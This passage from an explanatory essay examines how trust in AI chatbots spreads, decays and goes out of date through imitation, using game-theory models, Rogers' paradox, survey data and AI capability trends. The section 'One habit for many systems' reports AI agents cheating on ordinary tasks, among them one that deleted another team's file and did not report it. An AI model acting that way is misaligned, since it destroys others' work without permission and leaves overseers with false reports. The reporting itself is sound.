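None of these studies included a group that hadn't read about any failure, so they can't show how much trust the second algorithm lost. Participants may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes from the start, though several of the studies made this less likely by telling everyone that 35–40% of such calculations were wrong.

The effect on what people planned to do was modest. In one study, 299 Americans rated how likely they would be to apply for disability benefits if they needed them, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). The average was 3.2 after an algorithm's failure and 2.6 after a person's, so both groups still leaned towards applying.

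Losing trust in a second system can also be reasonable. Suppose the analyst discovers that her chatbot gets 30% of market estimates wrong, and she had expected a rival chatbot to get 5% wrong. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival has the same faults, she should now expect it to be wrong 17.5% of the time, or 7.5% if she puts that chance at 10%. If a check takes ten minutes and each error loses her an hour, checking saves time on average when the error rate is above about 17%. Whether she should check the rival's estimates therefore depends on how likely she thinks it is to share the faults. Two chatbots built on the same language model may well share them. Longoni and colleagues say the government systems were unlikely to, because agencies use different suppliers or build their own.

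### Faults within one system

Distrust can also spread between parts of a single system. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails. Researchers call her trust component-specific if she loses trust only in the cruise control, and system-wide if she also trusts the car's other driving aids less.

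In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight while doing a tracking task. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one impression of the whole system.

*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2010 article by Keller and Rice in which automated aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. An unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. However, the sample was small and came from one university, and the unreliable aid made up half of the system.

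Later experiments found that distrust of one bad aid still spread to the others with four gauges and with eight, even though one bad aid lowers a system's average reliability less when there are many good ones. Two aids with reliabilities of 100% and 70% average 85%, while seven perfect aids and one at 70% average about 96%, so people who judge a system by its average should be bothered less by the bad aid in the larger system. In the experiment with eight gauges, false alarms reduced trust in the other aids more than missed faults did.

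Rice and colleagues then tested the effect with imagined failures. They asked 94 Americans to picture a flight and another 120 to picture a drive in a rental car. Some of the first group were told that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and some of the second that the car's fuel light was faulty. These participants reported less trust in unrelated equipment, such as landing gear or a backup camera, than those who imagined the same trip without a fault. The overall effect was large, but it includes trust in the device that failed, so it doesn't show how much trust in the other devices fell.

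These experiments don't show whether one teammate's distrust makes another teammate distrustful. But participants in Longoni and colleagues' first studies learned of the failure from a news story, so distrust can spread without personal experience. The analyst might trust her own firm's tools less after reading about PwC's footnotes.

### When users can trust or check

When users lose trust, AI makers can also change how they behave. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and AI makers as two populations that adapt to each other. Users in the model show trust by checking less, so trust here is closer to unchecked use than to an expectation that the AI will perform well.

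Each user deals with one maker for ten rounds. The maker's AI is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. A user gains 4 points in each round she uses safe AI and loses 0.8 in each round she uses unsafe AI. She also loses *ε* points when she checks. The table gives the average payoff per round for the five strategies.

| What the user does | Payoff with a safe maker | Payoff with an unsafe maker |
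|---|---|---|
| Always uses AI and never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never uses AI | 0 | 0 |
| Checks every round and uses AI only if it was safe last time | 4 − *ε* | −0.08 − *ε* |
| Does the same, but checks less after three safe rounds in a row | 4 − 0.475*ε* | −0.08 − *ε* |
| Does the same, but gives up after three unsafe rounds in a row and then checks less | 4 − *ε* | −0.08 − 0.475*ε* |

A user who checks encounters unsafe AI only in the first of the ten rounds, so she loses an average of 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.08 per round. Under the last two strategies, a user always checks in three rounds and has a 25% chance of checking in each of the other seven. On average, she checks 4.75 times in ten rounds, or 0.475 times per round.

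Makers earn 4 points whenever someone uses their AI. Safety costs them 0.5, and in the main simulations an unsafe maker pays a penalty of only 0.1. With a user who never checks, a safe maker therefore earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns 3.9. With a user who checks, the unsafe maker makes a sale in only one round out of ten and averages 0.39. If a share *q* of users check and everyone else uses AI without checking, safety pays when

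3.5 > 3.9(1 − *q*) + 0.39*q*

This holds when *q* is above about 11%. A small minority of careful users can therefore protect everyone else, but once all makers are safe, a user who checks earns less than one who doesn't.

Users copy better-paid users, and makers copy better-paid makers. One version of the model does this with the Fermi rule in populations of 100. Another treats the populations as infinitely large, and a strategy used by a share *x* of users changes at the rate

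d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

where *f* is the strategy's payoff and *f̄* is the average payoff of all users. Strategies that pay better than average spread, and the others shrink. When every maker is safe, careful users start to copy careless ones. If the careful share falls below 11%, makers have a reason to cut safety.

### Cheap, costly and very costly checks

What happens next depends on when checking becomes worthwhile again. A user does best by using AI without checking if few makers are unsafe, and by quitting if nearly all are. Checking is best in between, and the width of that range follows from the payoffs above.

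| Cost of a check (*ε*) | Share of unsafe makers at which checking is the best choice |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% to 97% |
| 0.5 | 51% to 92% |
| 1 | 80% to 84% |

Bashir and colleagues simulated infinite populations in which all strategies were equally common at the start. When checking took little effort, makers quickly became safe, and the most common users were those who give up after repeated failures.

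At a cost of 0.5, the populations cycled. Users stopped checking once makers were safe, and makers then cut safety. More users then resumed checking, which made safety worthwhile for makers again. A survey at one point in the cycle would find widespread use of safe AI, and a later one could find users wary of unsafe AI.

At a cost of 1, users who never checked took over at first. Makers then became unsafe, and users abandoned AI altogether. Checking didn't prevent this because, as the table shows, it is the best choice only when between 80% and 84% of makers are unsafe. Above that, quitting is better.

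Even when checking costs little, it may only postpone the problem. According to the model's algebra, a state in which every maker is safe cannot last while the penalty is lower than the cost of safety, because users who don't check always earn slightly more in that state. But when checking costs 0.1, their advantage is small, so carelessness should spread slowly.

Bashir and colleagues also tested a version without copying, in which 100 users and 100 makers learned from their own payoffs. Most makers stayed safe at a cost of 1, and safety collapsed completely only at 2. The researchers credit this result to variety. Their learners picked a strategy at random 1% of the time, so checking never disappeared entirely. When learners did this 10% of the time, 56% of makers were still safe at a cost of 2. When they learned faster and almost never experimented, all makers were unsafe at a cost of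 1, just as in the version with copying. Imitation is dangerous in this model because it can leave no users who still check, and fast individual learning can do the same.

### What penalties can and cannot do

The algebra gives three simple outcomes that can last.

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Makers are safe and people use AI | The penalty is higher than the cost of safety |
| Makers are unsafe and people use AI anyway | The penalty is lower than the cost of safety, and users still gain from unsafe AI |
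| Makers are unsafe and people abandon AI | Users lose from unsafe AI |

With a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1, an unsafe maker earns 3 points from a user who never checks, while a safe maker earns 3.5. Makers then do better by being safe, even if no user checks. But the model penalizes every unsafe maker, and real inspectors might miss some. If they caught only one in five, the penalty would have to be five times as high to have the same effect.

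A strong penalty also can't bring people back after they have abandoned AI, because unsafe makers with no customers aren't penalized. Someone who starts using AI again without checking benefits only if more than one maker in six is safe. If checking takes only 0.1 points, she needs only about 3% of makers to be safe. Easy checking therefore helps restore trust as well as maintain it.

When penalties are weak, people abandon unsafe AI if they lose from using it and keep using it if they gain. Bashir and colleagues assume that people copy according to true payoffs, and they acknowledge leaving out incidents that are only partly visible. Suppose the loss of 0.8 points comes from the usual benefit of 4 and a harm of 4.8. If users notice less than five-sixths of the harm, they will think unsafe AI is worthwhile and keep using it. Continued use seems more likely with false citations, because analysts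 see the time they save every week but seldom see the damage.

Bashir and colleagues did not fit the model to data. The users in it also can't switch from an unsafe maker to a safer one, as the analyst's firm could by buying a different chatbot. Such competition might restore safety sooner than checking does, if customers can tell which product is safer.

### How other people's use can bring someone back

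Someone who has quit using AI gets no new evidence about it, which is the hot stove effect again. Jerker Denrell and Gaël Le Mens pointed out in 2007 that other people can lead someone to try a thing again without first changing her opinion of it. A person who dislikes a restaurant may go back because her friends like it, and the new meal may improve her opinion. Friends can therefore come to share opinions just because they keep trying the same things.

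In the earlier example, the people who gave up on a chatbot after checking ten answers believed on average that it was wrong 21% of the time, when the true rate was 5%. If colleagues persuade one of them to check ten more answers, her estimate should fall to about 13%. If she checks 50 more instead, it should fall to about 8%. She may have another unlucky run and quit again. Someone who returns without checking answers learns nothing about the error rate.

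Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's (2022) experiments on modest conformity, described earlier, show that this can work for a whole group. Copying helped people return to an option that was better on average but sometimes paid badly, even though many of them had learned to avoid it. In their model, copying that was too strong could instead lock the group into avoiding the option.

Groups recover in this way only if enough people carry on. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users quit each month, and 20% of those who have quit would return each month if all their colleagues used it. If only half of their colleagues use it, 10% return. With *u* as the share of people who use the chatbot, the numbers quitting and returning balance when

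0.05*u* = 0.2*u*(1 − *u*)

This gives *u* = 75%. If half of the users hide their use, people see fewer reasons to return, and use settles at 50%.

Suppose a scandal drives people away for a few months, after which quitting falls back to 5%. If 20% of people still use the chatbot then, use takes 16 months to climb to 60%. If only 2% do, it takes almost three years. If nobody does, use never recovers through imitation, and the office would need some other reason to try again, such as a new version or an order from management. The formula doesn't account for how good the chatbot is, so colleagues could just as easily draw someone back to a tool she was right to give up.

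There is little evidence on whether people who quit an AI tool at work return to it when their coworkers keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, for instance, didn't examine this question in their study of Microsoft engineers.

### Trust and use among programmers

Surveys can at least show whether trust and use have risen and fallen together. Stack Overflow has asked programmers about AI every year since 2023.

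| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy | View AI favourably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | – | – | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 31% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 60% |
| 2026 | 83% | Not comparable | Not comparable | 62% |

The figures for use up to 2025 come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the 83% comes from a training company's summary, Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). The figures for trust and the earlier figures for favourable views come from Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, and the figures for distrust come from The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Stack Overflow has also published a lower pair of trust figures, a fall from 40% to 29%, quoted in ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Trust drops by about ten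 points in both pairs.

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 points while trust fell by 10. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents this as the year's main finding. Some earlier users probably lost trust, unless the 2025 survey reached a more sceptical group of people. The programmers who started using AI in 2025 may also have been more sceptical than existing users, but the difference would have to be extreme to explain the whole drop. If the trust question had gone only to users, and every earlier user had kept the same opinion, trust would have fallen to 34% only if none of the new users trusted AI.

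Some people may have lost trust in AI because they used it more. At an error rate of 5%, someone who asks an AI one question each working day gets a wrong answer about once a month, while someone who asks 20 gets about one a day and has many more mistakes to remember. Programmers in 2025 complained most about answers that were almost right, according to ADTmag. These answers can waste time even when they look plausible and the code runs.

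It's harder to say whether trust has recovered, because the trust figures for 2026 aren't comparable with earlier ones. The share with a favourable view is a better guide, and it rose only from 60% to 62%. The long decline seems to have stopped, but most of the lost goodwill hasn't come back.

Even that comparison is uncertain. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that programmers choose whether to take part, and that those who often visit Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. The survey's question about AI use also changed in 2026. The number of respondents fell from more than 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026, and only 14,428 of the 2026 respondents answered the question about their view of AI.

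People who use AI more tend to like it more. In 2026, Stack Overflow found that 71% of daily users had a favourable view, compared with 62% of all respondents. This is consistent with the opposite trends in 2025, since people who like AI can be its heaviest users in any given year even as users as a whole become more critical. The survey can't show whether frequent use improves people's opinions of AI or whether people who already like it use it more.

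A third of programmers still trusted AI's accuracy in 2025, and more of them used it than ever before. By contrast, nearly all the growers in the New Mexico village who had planted hybrid corn gave it up within two years. The surveys of programmers are weak evidence about consultants or the general public, because programmers can often test an answer by running the code.

The surveys also don't show that imitation kept use high while trust fell. They sample different people each year and don't establish what respondents' colleagues were doing. Use may have stayed high because employers required AI, the tools improved, or programmers worried about falling behind. Programmers may also have found AI useful without trusting it. Suppose a correct answer saves a programmer 30 minutes, a wrong one saves nothing, and she spends ten minutes testing each answer. If a third of the answers are wrong,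 she still saves ten minutes per question on average. She would have reason to stop only if more than two-thirds were wrong, so her trust could fall a long way before her use did, whether or not anyone around her used AI.

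## Copying old habits when AI systems change

Two years ago, a few of the analyst's colleagues may have tested the chatbot, found that it got nearly every citation right and reasonably stopped checking. The firm has since changed chatbots three times, but newcomers still copy people who copied the original testers. If nobody has tested the current chatbot, the habit of not checking rests on evidence about a system the firm no longer uses.

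### When copying stops paying

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) explored this problem with an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, whose environment changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps make the effort to work out for themselves which behaviour suits the current environment. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which is easier but may leave them with an outdated behaviour.

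When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they might copy has just learned what works, so copiers get almost the same information with less effort. If everyone copies, nobody checks the environment for changes, and behaviour eventually becomes unrelated to it. Copying therefore spreads until copiers do no better than individual learners. Individual learners do equally well however many others copy, so average success ends up the same as if nobody could copy. Researchers call this Rogers' paradox.

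Let *b* be the benefit of the right behaviour, *c* the share of that benefit spent on learning it individually, *u* the chance that the environment changes in each generation, and *p* the share of the population who copy. If copying is free, the gains are

Individual learner: *b*(1 − *c*)

Copier: *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) ÷ [1 − *p*(1 − *u*)]

The formula for copiers adds up the chances that somebody learned the copied behaviour one, two or more generations ago and that the environment hasn't changed since. An outdated behaviour brings no benefit on average, because it is as likely to harm as to help.

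The table applies this to an office where knowing how far to rely on the current chatbot is worth 100 points, testing it subtracts 20, and the chatbot has a 5% chance of changing between one group of newcomers and the next.

| Share who copy | Gain from testing | Gain from copying | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| 50% | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| 79% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 90% | 80 | 66 | 67 |
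| Everybody | – | 0 | 0 |

The office does best when about half its staff copy. But at that point anyone who tests could gain ten points by switching to copying, so copying keeps spreading until it reaches 79%. Economists would call this a free-rider problem, since each person would rather leave the testing to others. The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes experiments in which people explored less in groups than alone, although it describes the overall evidence as mixed.

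Real groups may not reach the point where copying no longer helps, because people in the laboratory often copy less than would be best for them, as *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* also notes. In the table, stopping short of that point raises the average for everyone.

### An AI that learns from everyone

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) asked whether an AI trained on everything people know would remove the paradox. They simulated 1,000 agents in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Agents with the best behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving each step, and the rest have an 85% chance. New agents replace those that die and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning.

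An agent that learns individually succeeds 66% of the time, and a 5% penalty reduces this to 0.95 × 0.66 = 62.7%. If all agents learn this way, the share who find the right behaviour and survive the step is 0.627 × 0.93, or about 0.58. The researchers use this share to measure the population's success. When they let agents copy one another without a penalty, long-run success was still about 0.58.

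They then added an AI that agents could also copy without penalty. After each step, the AI's chance of being right became the population average. Long-run success again stayed at about 0.58, even when they made copying other people less reliable than copying the AI or gave it a larger penalty. An AI like this can spread what people know, but it can't spread news of a change in the world until some of them have found out for themselves.

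Success did rise when agents used critical social learning, which means copying first, judging the result, and working the matter out oneself if it looks wrong. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, had proposed this as a solution to Rogers' original paradox. A critical learner fails only if both methods fail. If the AI is right 58% of the time, the learner's chance of success is

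1 − (1 − 0.58) × (1 − 0.627) ≈ 84%

The AI learns from these more successful agents, so its answers improve too. The gain was smaller when the world changed very quickly.

Collins and colleagues made the AI unavailable whenever it looked worse than individual learning. Agents used it much less, but their long-run success didn't change. An agent that avoids a bad AI falls back on individual learning, and the population's average success was already at that level. No rule about when to consult the AI can give an agent a second chance after a particular answer fails, as critical learning does.

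This second chance depends on noticing the failure. Agents in the simulation can always tell whether what they copied worked. If they noticed only half of the AI's failures, the 84% above would drop to about 71%, and if they noticed none, to 58%. An analyst who pastes in a false citation and hears nothing about it for a year is close to the case where no failures are noticed.

Collins and colleagues also simulated what happens if using AI weakens people's skills. Each time an agent learned from the AI, its success rate at individual learning fell by a tenth, so five uses would reduce it from 62.7% to 37%. Critical learners then did worse in the long run than without this loss. When they could also copy other people, with a larger penalty but no loss of skill, they came to prefer people and success stayed high. The researchers assumed the size of the loss, so the simulation doesn't show how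 much skill real users lose.

Today's AI systems also learn from more than human writing. Collins and colleagues mention systems that run their own code or search the web, and tested an AI that could learn about the world directly. Success rose substantially when this learning took few resources and was usually right. When the learning was often wrong, it lowered success unless people judged the AI's answers critically. A follow-up, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), let agents learn from one another or from three different AI systems. Matching each learner to a suitable source also overcame the paradox.

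### From copying an AI to copying its users

The agents in these simulations learn about the world from an AI, whereas the analyst is copying a colleague's reliance on an AI that itself changes. Rogers' original model is closer to her situation if we treat the chatbot as the environment and testing it as individual learning. In both the model and her situation, copied information stays current only if somebody keeps testing, and everyone has a reason to leave the testing to others. The analyst could also use critical social learning by adopting her colleagues' habit, checking a sample of citations anyway, and changing the habit if she finds too many errors.

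In the models, snerdwumps with outdated behaviour do worse, so copying stops spreading once too much information is old. This limit may not apply in the office, where skipping the check can look as good as ever after the chatbot has got worse. Copying could then spread past the 79% in the table, and at 90% the average gain would be 67 points, less than if everyone had tested the chatbot for themselves.

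An office also has options that snerdwumps don't. New versions of a chatbot usually come with a name and a release date, so staff can tell when their old evidence is out of date. They can also share test results. In Rogers' model, every individual learner loses the full 20 points. If one analyst tests each new version and sends the results to 99 colleagues, the loss averages 0.2 points per person, and everybody has current information. The firm would have to give that analyst time to run the tests, since she gains no more from them than anyone else does.

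### Long quiet periods

Testing is easiest to neglect when nothing has changed for a while. *Conformists may kill civilizations* (Jones, 2009) describes a model by Peter Richerson and the biologist Hal Whitehead that simulates environments where most of the variation comes from large, infrequent changes, a pattern known as red noise. During quiet periods, copying the majority works better than learning individually, which takes more effort, so individual learners become rare. When a large change comes, too few individual learners are left to find a new way of living, and the population can collapse.

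The risk of collapse was greatest in small populations and when individual learning had serious drawbacks. Copying successful people instead of the majority made collapse less likely, because anyone who adapted would attract imitators. Whitehead and Richerson suggested their model might help explain the decline of the Maya and the disappearance of the Norse from Greenland. Luke Rendell, who led the copying tournament, told Jones that the idea was plausible but that researchers lacked the data on human learning to test it.

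Staff turnover could have a similar effect in an office. Suppose all 100 analysts tested the chatbot when it arrived, 20 leave at random each year, and their replacements only copy their colleagues. After five years, about 33 analysts would have tested any chatbot, and after ten years about 11 would. The analysts' behaviour would look the same throughout, so an outsider couldn't tell from it that most of the knowledge behind the habit had gone.

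A firm can recover from this more easily than a medieval settlement could, for instance by hiring someone to run tests. AI has also rarely gone long without changing lately, but its performance on an individual task might still stay the same for a while. A chatbot could handle citations equally well through six releases, until nobody checked them anymore, and then do much worse in the seventh.

Conformity can be harmless if enough people keep testing. Kandler and Laland (2013) modelled populations with different mixtures of learning strategies and found that, in rapidly changing environments, people were best adapted when a relatively large share learned individually and copiers strongly tended to follow the majority. When many people test, the majority is more likely to be up to date, so conformity helps the others catch up. Following the majority is dangerous in an office where most people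 copied one another.

### Why copying won the tournament

Copying did far better in the tournament that *Why Copy Others?* describes, even though the simulated environment kept changing. The organisers offered a €10,000 prize and received 104 strategies. Agents could choose among 100 behaviours, each with its own payoff, which occasionally changed at random. In each round, an agent could try out a new behaviour, observe others, or use a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn a payoff.

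The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing others and accounted for the age of its information. Copying worked because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw few of the failures.

The payoffs followed an exponential distribution, in which most behaviours pay little and a few pay a lot. Suppose the average payoff is 10 points. An agent that tries a behaviour at random can expect 10 points from it. If another agent has tried five behaviours and uses the best of them, its expected payoff is

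10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 23

An observer who copies that agent can also expect about 23 points, as long as the payoff hasn't changed and the observer copies correctly. Rogers' model leaves out this advantage because his snerdwumps don't choose among several behaviours they have tried.

The tournament is therefore good evidence against the idea that copying is merely an easy way to get outdated information. It doesn't overturn Rogers' conclusion about average success, because the organisers scored each strategy by how common it became, and a strategy can take over a population without making its members better off.

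Its agents also had better feedback than the analyst does. Each time they used a behaviour, they saw its payoff, and agents with the best strategies learned mostly just after their payoffs had fallen. The analyst can't time her learning this way, because nothing she can see gets worse right away when false citations increase. Her colleagues will still display the habits they consider best, but they will judge those habits mainly by how much time they save.

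### How fast a habit goes out of date

According to Rogers' formula, if the chance of a change between groups of newcomers is 15% instead of 5%, copying stops being better than testing once 29% of the office copies, instead of 79%. An office that kept copying at the old 79% rate would average about 60 points, below the 80 it could get if everyone ran their own tests.

The research organisation METR measures progress in AI by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that multiplies them by

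2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Under the earlier trend, which METR (2026) describes as a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, time horizons grew by a factor of only 3.3 a year. The newer rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons themselves were less certain.

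Even specialists can fall behind at this pace. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon on software tasks would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, though the estimate was very rough. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. An analyst who is cautious because a colleague had a bad week with a chatbot in 2025 is probably further behind than Cotra was.

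Time horizons describe the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, a success rate too low for a firm's client reports. Longer horizons also don't mean that a chatbot invents fewer citations. Progress is uneven too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. A habit from last year could therefore be too cautious for writing code and too trusting for planning a research project.

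### One habit for many systems

Copying can also go wrong even when no time has passed, because the person copied may use a different system. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. Across 25 scenarios, the agents' cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

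Suppose a firm loses five hours to each undetected shortcut, and a check that would catch it takes ten minutes. Checking saves time on average if the agent cheats more than 3.3% of the time. The table assumes that each model cheats as often at the firm as it did in the tests.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Expected loss without a check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 minutes | Accept |
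| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 3 minutes | Accept |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 24 minutes | Check |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 56 minutes | Check |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 188 minutes | Check |

A colleague who never checks GPT-6.2 Astra's work for shortcuts could be right not to, but someone who copied him while using Gemini 3.8 Flash would lose about three hours per task. Knowing the product family isn't enough either, since one Gemini 4 model cheated more than twice as often as another. Cheating rates in the analyst's own work could be quite different, and a model that rarely cheats may still make honest mistakes. But people who say they "use AI" for a job may be using systems that need very different amounts of checking.

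### Too trusting or too cautious

When a chatbot changes, an old habit can lead people to rely on it too much or too little. The table uses the analyst's earlier figures for citations, which were half an hour for a check and 40 hours for a missed error. It also includes a spreadsheet model that takes her three hours to build by hand, or half an hour to check if a chatbot builds it. If the chatbot's version fails the check, she has to build the model herself.

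| What changes | Habit that the office keeps | Time lost each time |
|---|---|---|
| Citation errors rise from 1% to 5% | Skip the check | 90 minutes |
| Citation errors fall from 5% to 1% | Check everything | 6 minutes |
| The chatbot's success with spreadsheets rises from 10% to 90% | Build them by hand | 132 minutes |

When the chatbot succeeded with only one spreadsheet in ten, trying it first took 30 + 0.9 × 180 = 192 minutes on average, so building by hand was the better habit. Now that it succeeds with nine in ten, trying it first takes an average of 30 + 0.1 × 180 = 48 minutes. An office that still builds every spreadsheet by hand is underrelying on the chatbot, and it loses more time per task this way than through the unchecked citations.

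As in the hot stove effect, an office that builds its spreadsheets by hand gets no evidence that the chatbot has improved. Nobody complains about the spreadsheets, and newcomers see competent people doing careful work and copy them. To find out what it is missing, the office would have to try each new version of the chatbot on a few of the jobs that staff had stopped giving to the old one.

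## When copying outpaces the correction of errors

Occasionally, one of the analyst's colleagues looks up a cited article, finds that it doesn't exist, and goes back to checking citations. In the same week, two newcomers may learn from the people around them not to check. Whether unchecked use of AI grows or shrinks in the office depends on whether people pick up the habit faster than others drop it.

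### Two rates

A simple model shows how this works. It is an illustration with made-up numbers and doesn't describe any real office. Let *x* be the share of people with a habit of misplaced unchecked use, meaning that they accept most of a chatbot's answers unchecked on work where checking would be worthwhile. Others copy the habit at a rate *b*, and people's own experience ends it at a rate *g*. The share changes at the rate

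d*x*/d*t* = *bx*(1 − *x*) − *gx*

The first term is again Henrich's model of copying, and the second is the correction of errors. Epidemiologists use the same equation for an infection that people can catch again after they recover.

The correction rate has four parts:

*g* = uses per week × error rate × chance of checking × chance that a found error changes the habit

Suppose someone with the habit asks 50 questions a week, 4% of the answers are wrong, she checks one answer in ten, and each error she finds has a 25% chance of ending the habit. Then *g* = 50 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.05 a week. She gets two wrong answers a week but finds only one every five weeks, so she keeps the habit for 20 weeks on average.

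Now let *b* be 0.2 a week. While the habit is rare, each person who has it passes it on about once every five weeks, or to four others before giving it up. It spreads until so many people have it that few are left to copy it. Growth stops when *b*(1 − *x*) = *g*, which gives

*x* = 1 − *g* ÷ *b* = 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 75%

If 5% of the office had the habit at first, half would have it in about 22 weeks. If *g* is greater than *b*, people drop the habit faster than they pass it on, and it dies out however many had it at first. In the table, *b* stays at 0.2 and the other numbers change one at a time.

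| What changes | *g* per week | Share who end up with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 75% |
| People check two answers in ten | 0.10 | 50% |
| Every error they find ends the habit | 0.20 | 0% |
| They ask only ten questions a week | 0.01 | 95% |
| 20% of answers are wrong | 0.25 | 0% |
| 1% of answers are wrong | 0.0125 | 94% |

The chatbot is just as unreliable for occasional users, but they learn this slowly because they see so few answers. Complaints from other people would speed up the correction. If clients traced 2% of the unchecked errors back to the person responsible, and that person always dropped the habit as a result, *g* would rise to 0.086 and the habit would settle at 57%.

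### When the rates themselves change

People may check less as their colleagues stop checking, as they do in Biswas's simulations. Suppose someone with the habit checks one answer in ten when nobody else has it, and checks proportionally fewer as the share of colleagues without the habit shrinks. Correction then weakens as fast as copying runs out of people to convert, so the habit spreads to everyone instead of stopping at 75%. If people instead stopped checking abruptly once most of their colleagues had, the office could have a tipping point, as in the two-option version of Biswas's model.

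A more accurate chatbot slows correction because users encounter fewer errors, but it also justifies more unchecked use. Suppose a check takes three minutes and a missed error wastes two hours. Checking then saves time on average when more than 2.5% of answers are wrong. The last column of the table assumes that people with the habit skip nine in ten checks and everyone else checks every answer.

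| Answers that are wrong | Share who skip most checks | Time lost by skipping one check | Average loss per answer in the whole office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 21 minutes | None |
| 10% | 38% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 4% | 75% | 1.8 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 2% | 88% | Saves 0.6 minutes | Saves 0.5 minutes |

The office loses most with a mediocre chatbot, because people soon learn to check a terrible one and a very good one rarely needs checking. With these numbers, the losses are greatest when the chatbot's error rate is about 9%.

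Checking can spread by copying too. Suppose people who check persuade those who don't at a rate *w*, perhaps by warning them about an invented citation. The equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *w*)*x*(1 − *x*) − *gx*

With *w* at 0.1, the habit settles at 50% instead of 75%. At 0.15 it dies out. The habit still passes from person to person faster than the warning does, but enough people also drop it after finding errors themselves. If nobody ever found an error for themselves, warnings would have to spread faster than the habit to get rid of it.

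### Groups that share too much too soon

The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to copy everyone else, but people in real offices learn mostly from those they talk to. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that more talking can leave a group worse off.

In his example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only two try the new one. Both get slightly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time. If all four hear both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 46%. Everyone then uses the old treatment, and since using it produces no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the most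 optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, she would still have put the chance at 56% and tried the new treatment again.

Zollman simulated small groups of such researchers. Groups in which each person heard from only two neighbours chose the better treatment more often, but more slowly, than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. He then tested every possible network of six people. All of them succeeded in roughly 80–90% of runs, and those with fewer connections did better. It made no difference whether some people had many more connections than others. This was early work in network epistemology, which Zollman (2025) describes as the study of how a social network's structure affects the beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon.

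Checking citations is like the new treatment, because people learn whether checks are worthwhile only by making them. If everyone in the analyst's office made a few checks and honestly shared what they found, a run of clean results could persuade them all to stop, even if nobody copied anyone else's habits. Sharing trial results worked better in the earlier model of information cascades, because there each person tried the tool whatever the others had chosen.

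The effect is fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, pointed out that Zollman's old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. By the formula used earlier for a chatbot's error rate, telling the two apart reliably would take about 1.5 million patients. They reran the simulations with success rates of up to 70%, groups of 4 to 100 people, and between one and 6,000 trials per person in each round. Fewer connections helped only when there were few researchers, each gathered little evidence at a time, and the treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise, having fewer connections only slowed the group down. In a preprint of the article, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation".

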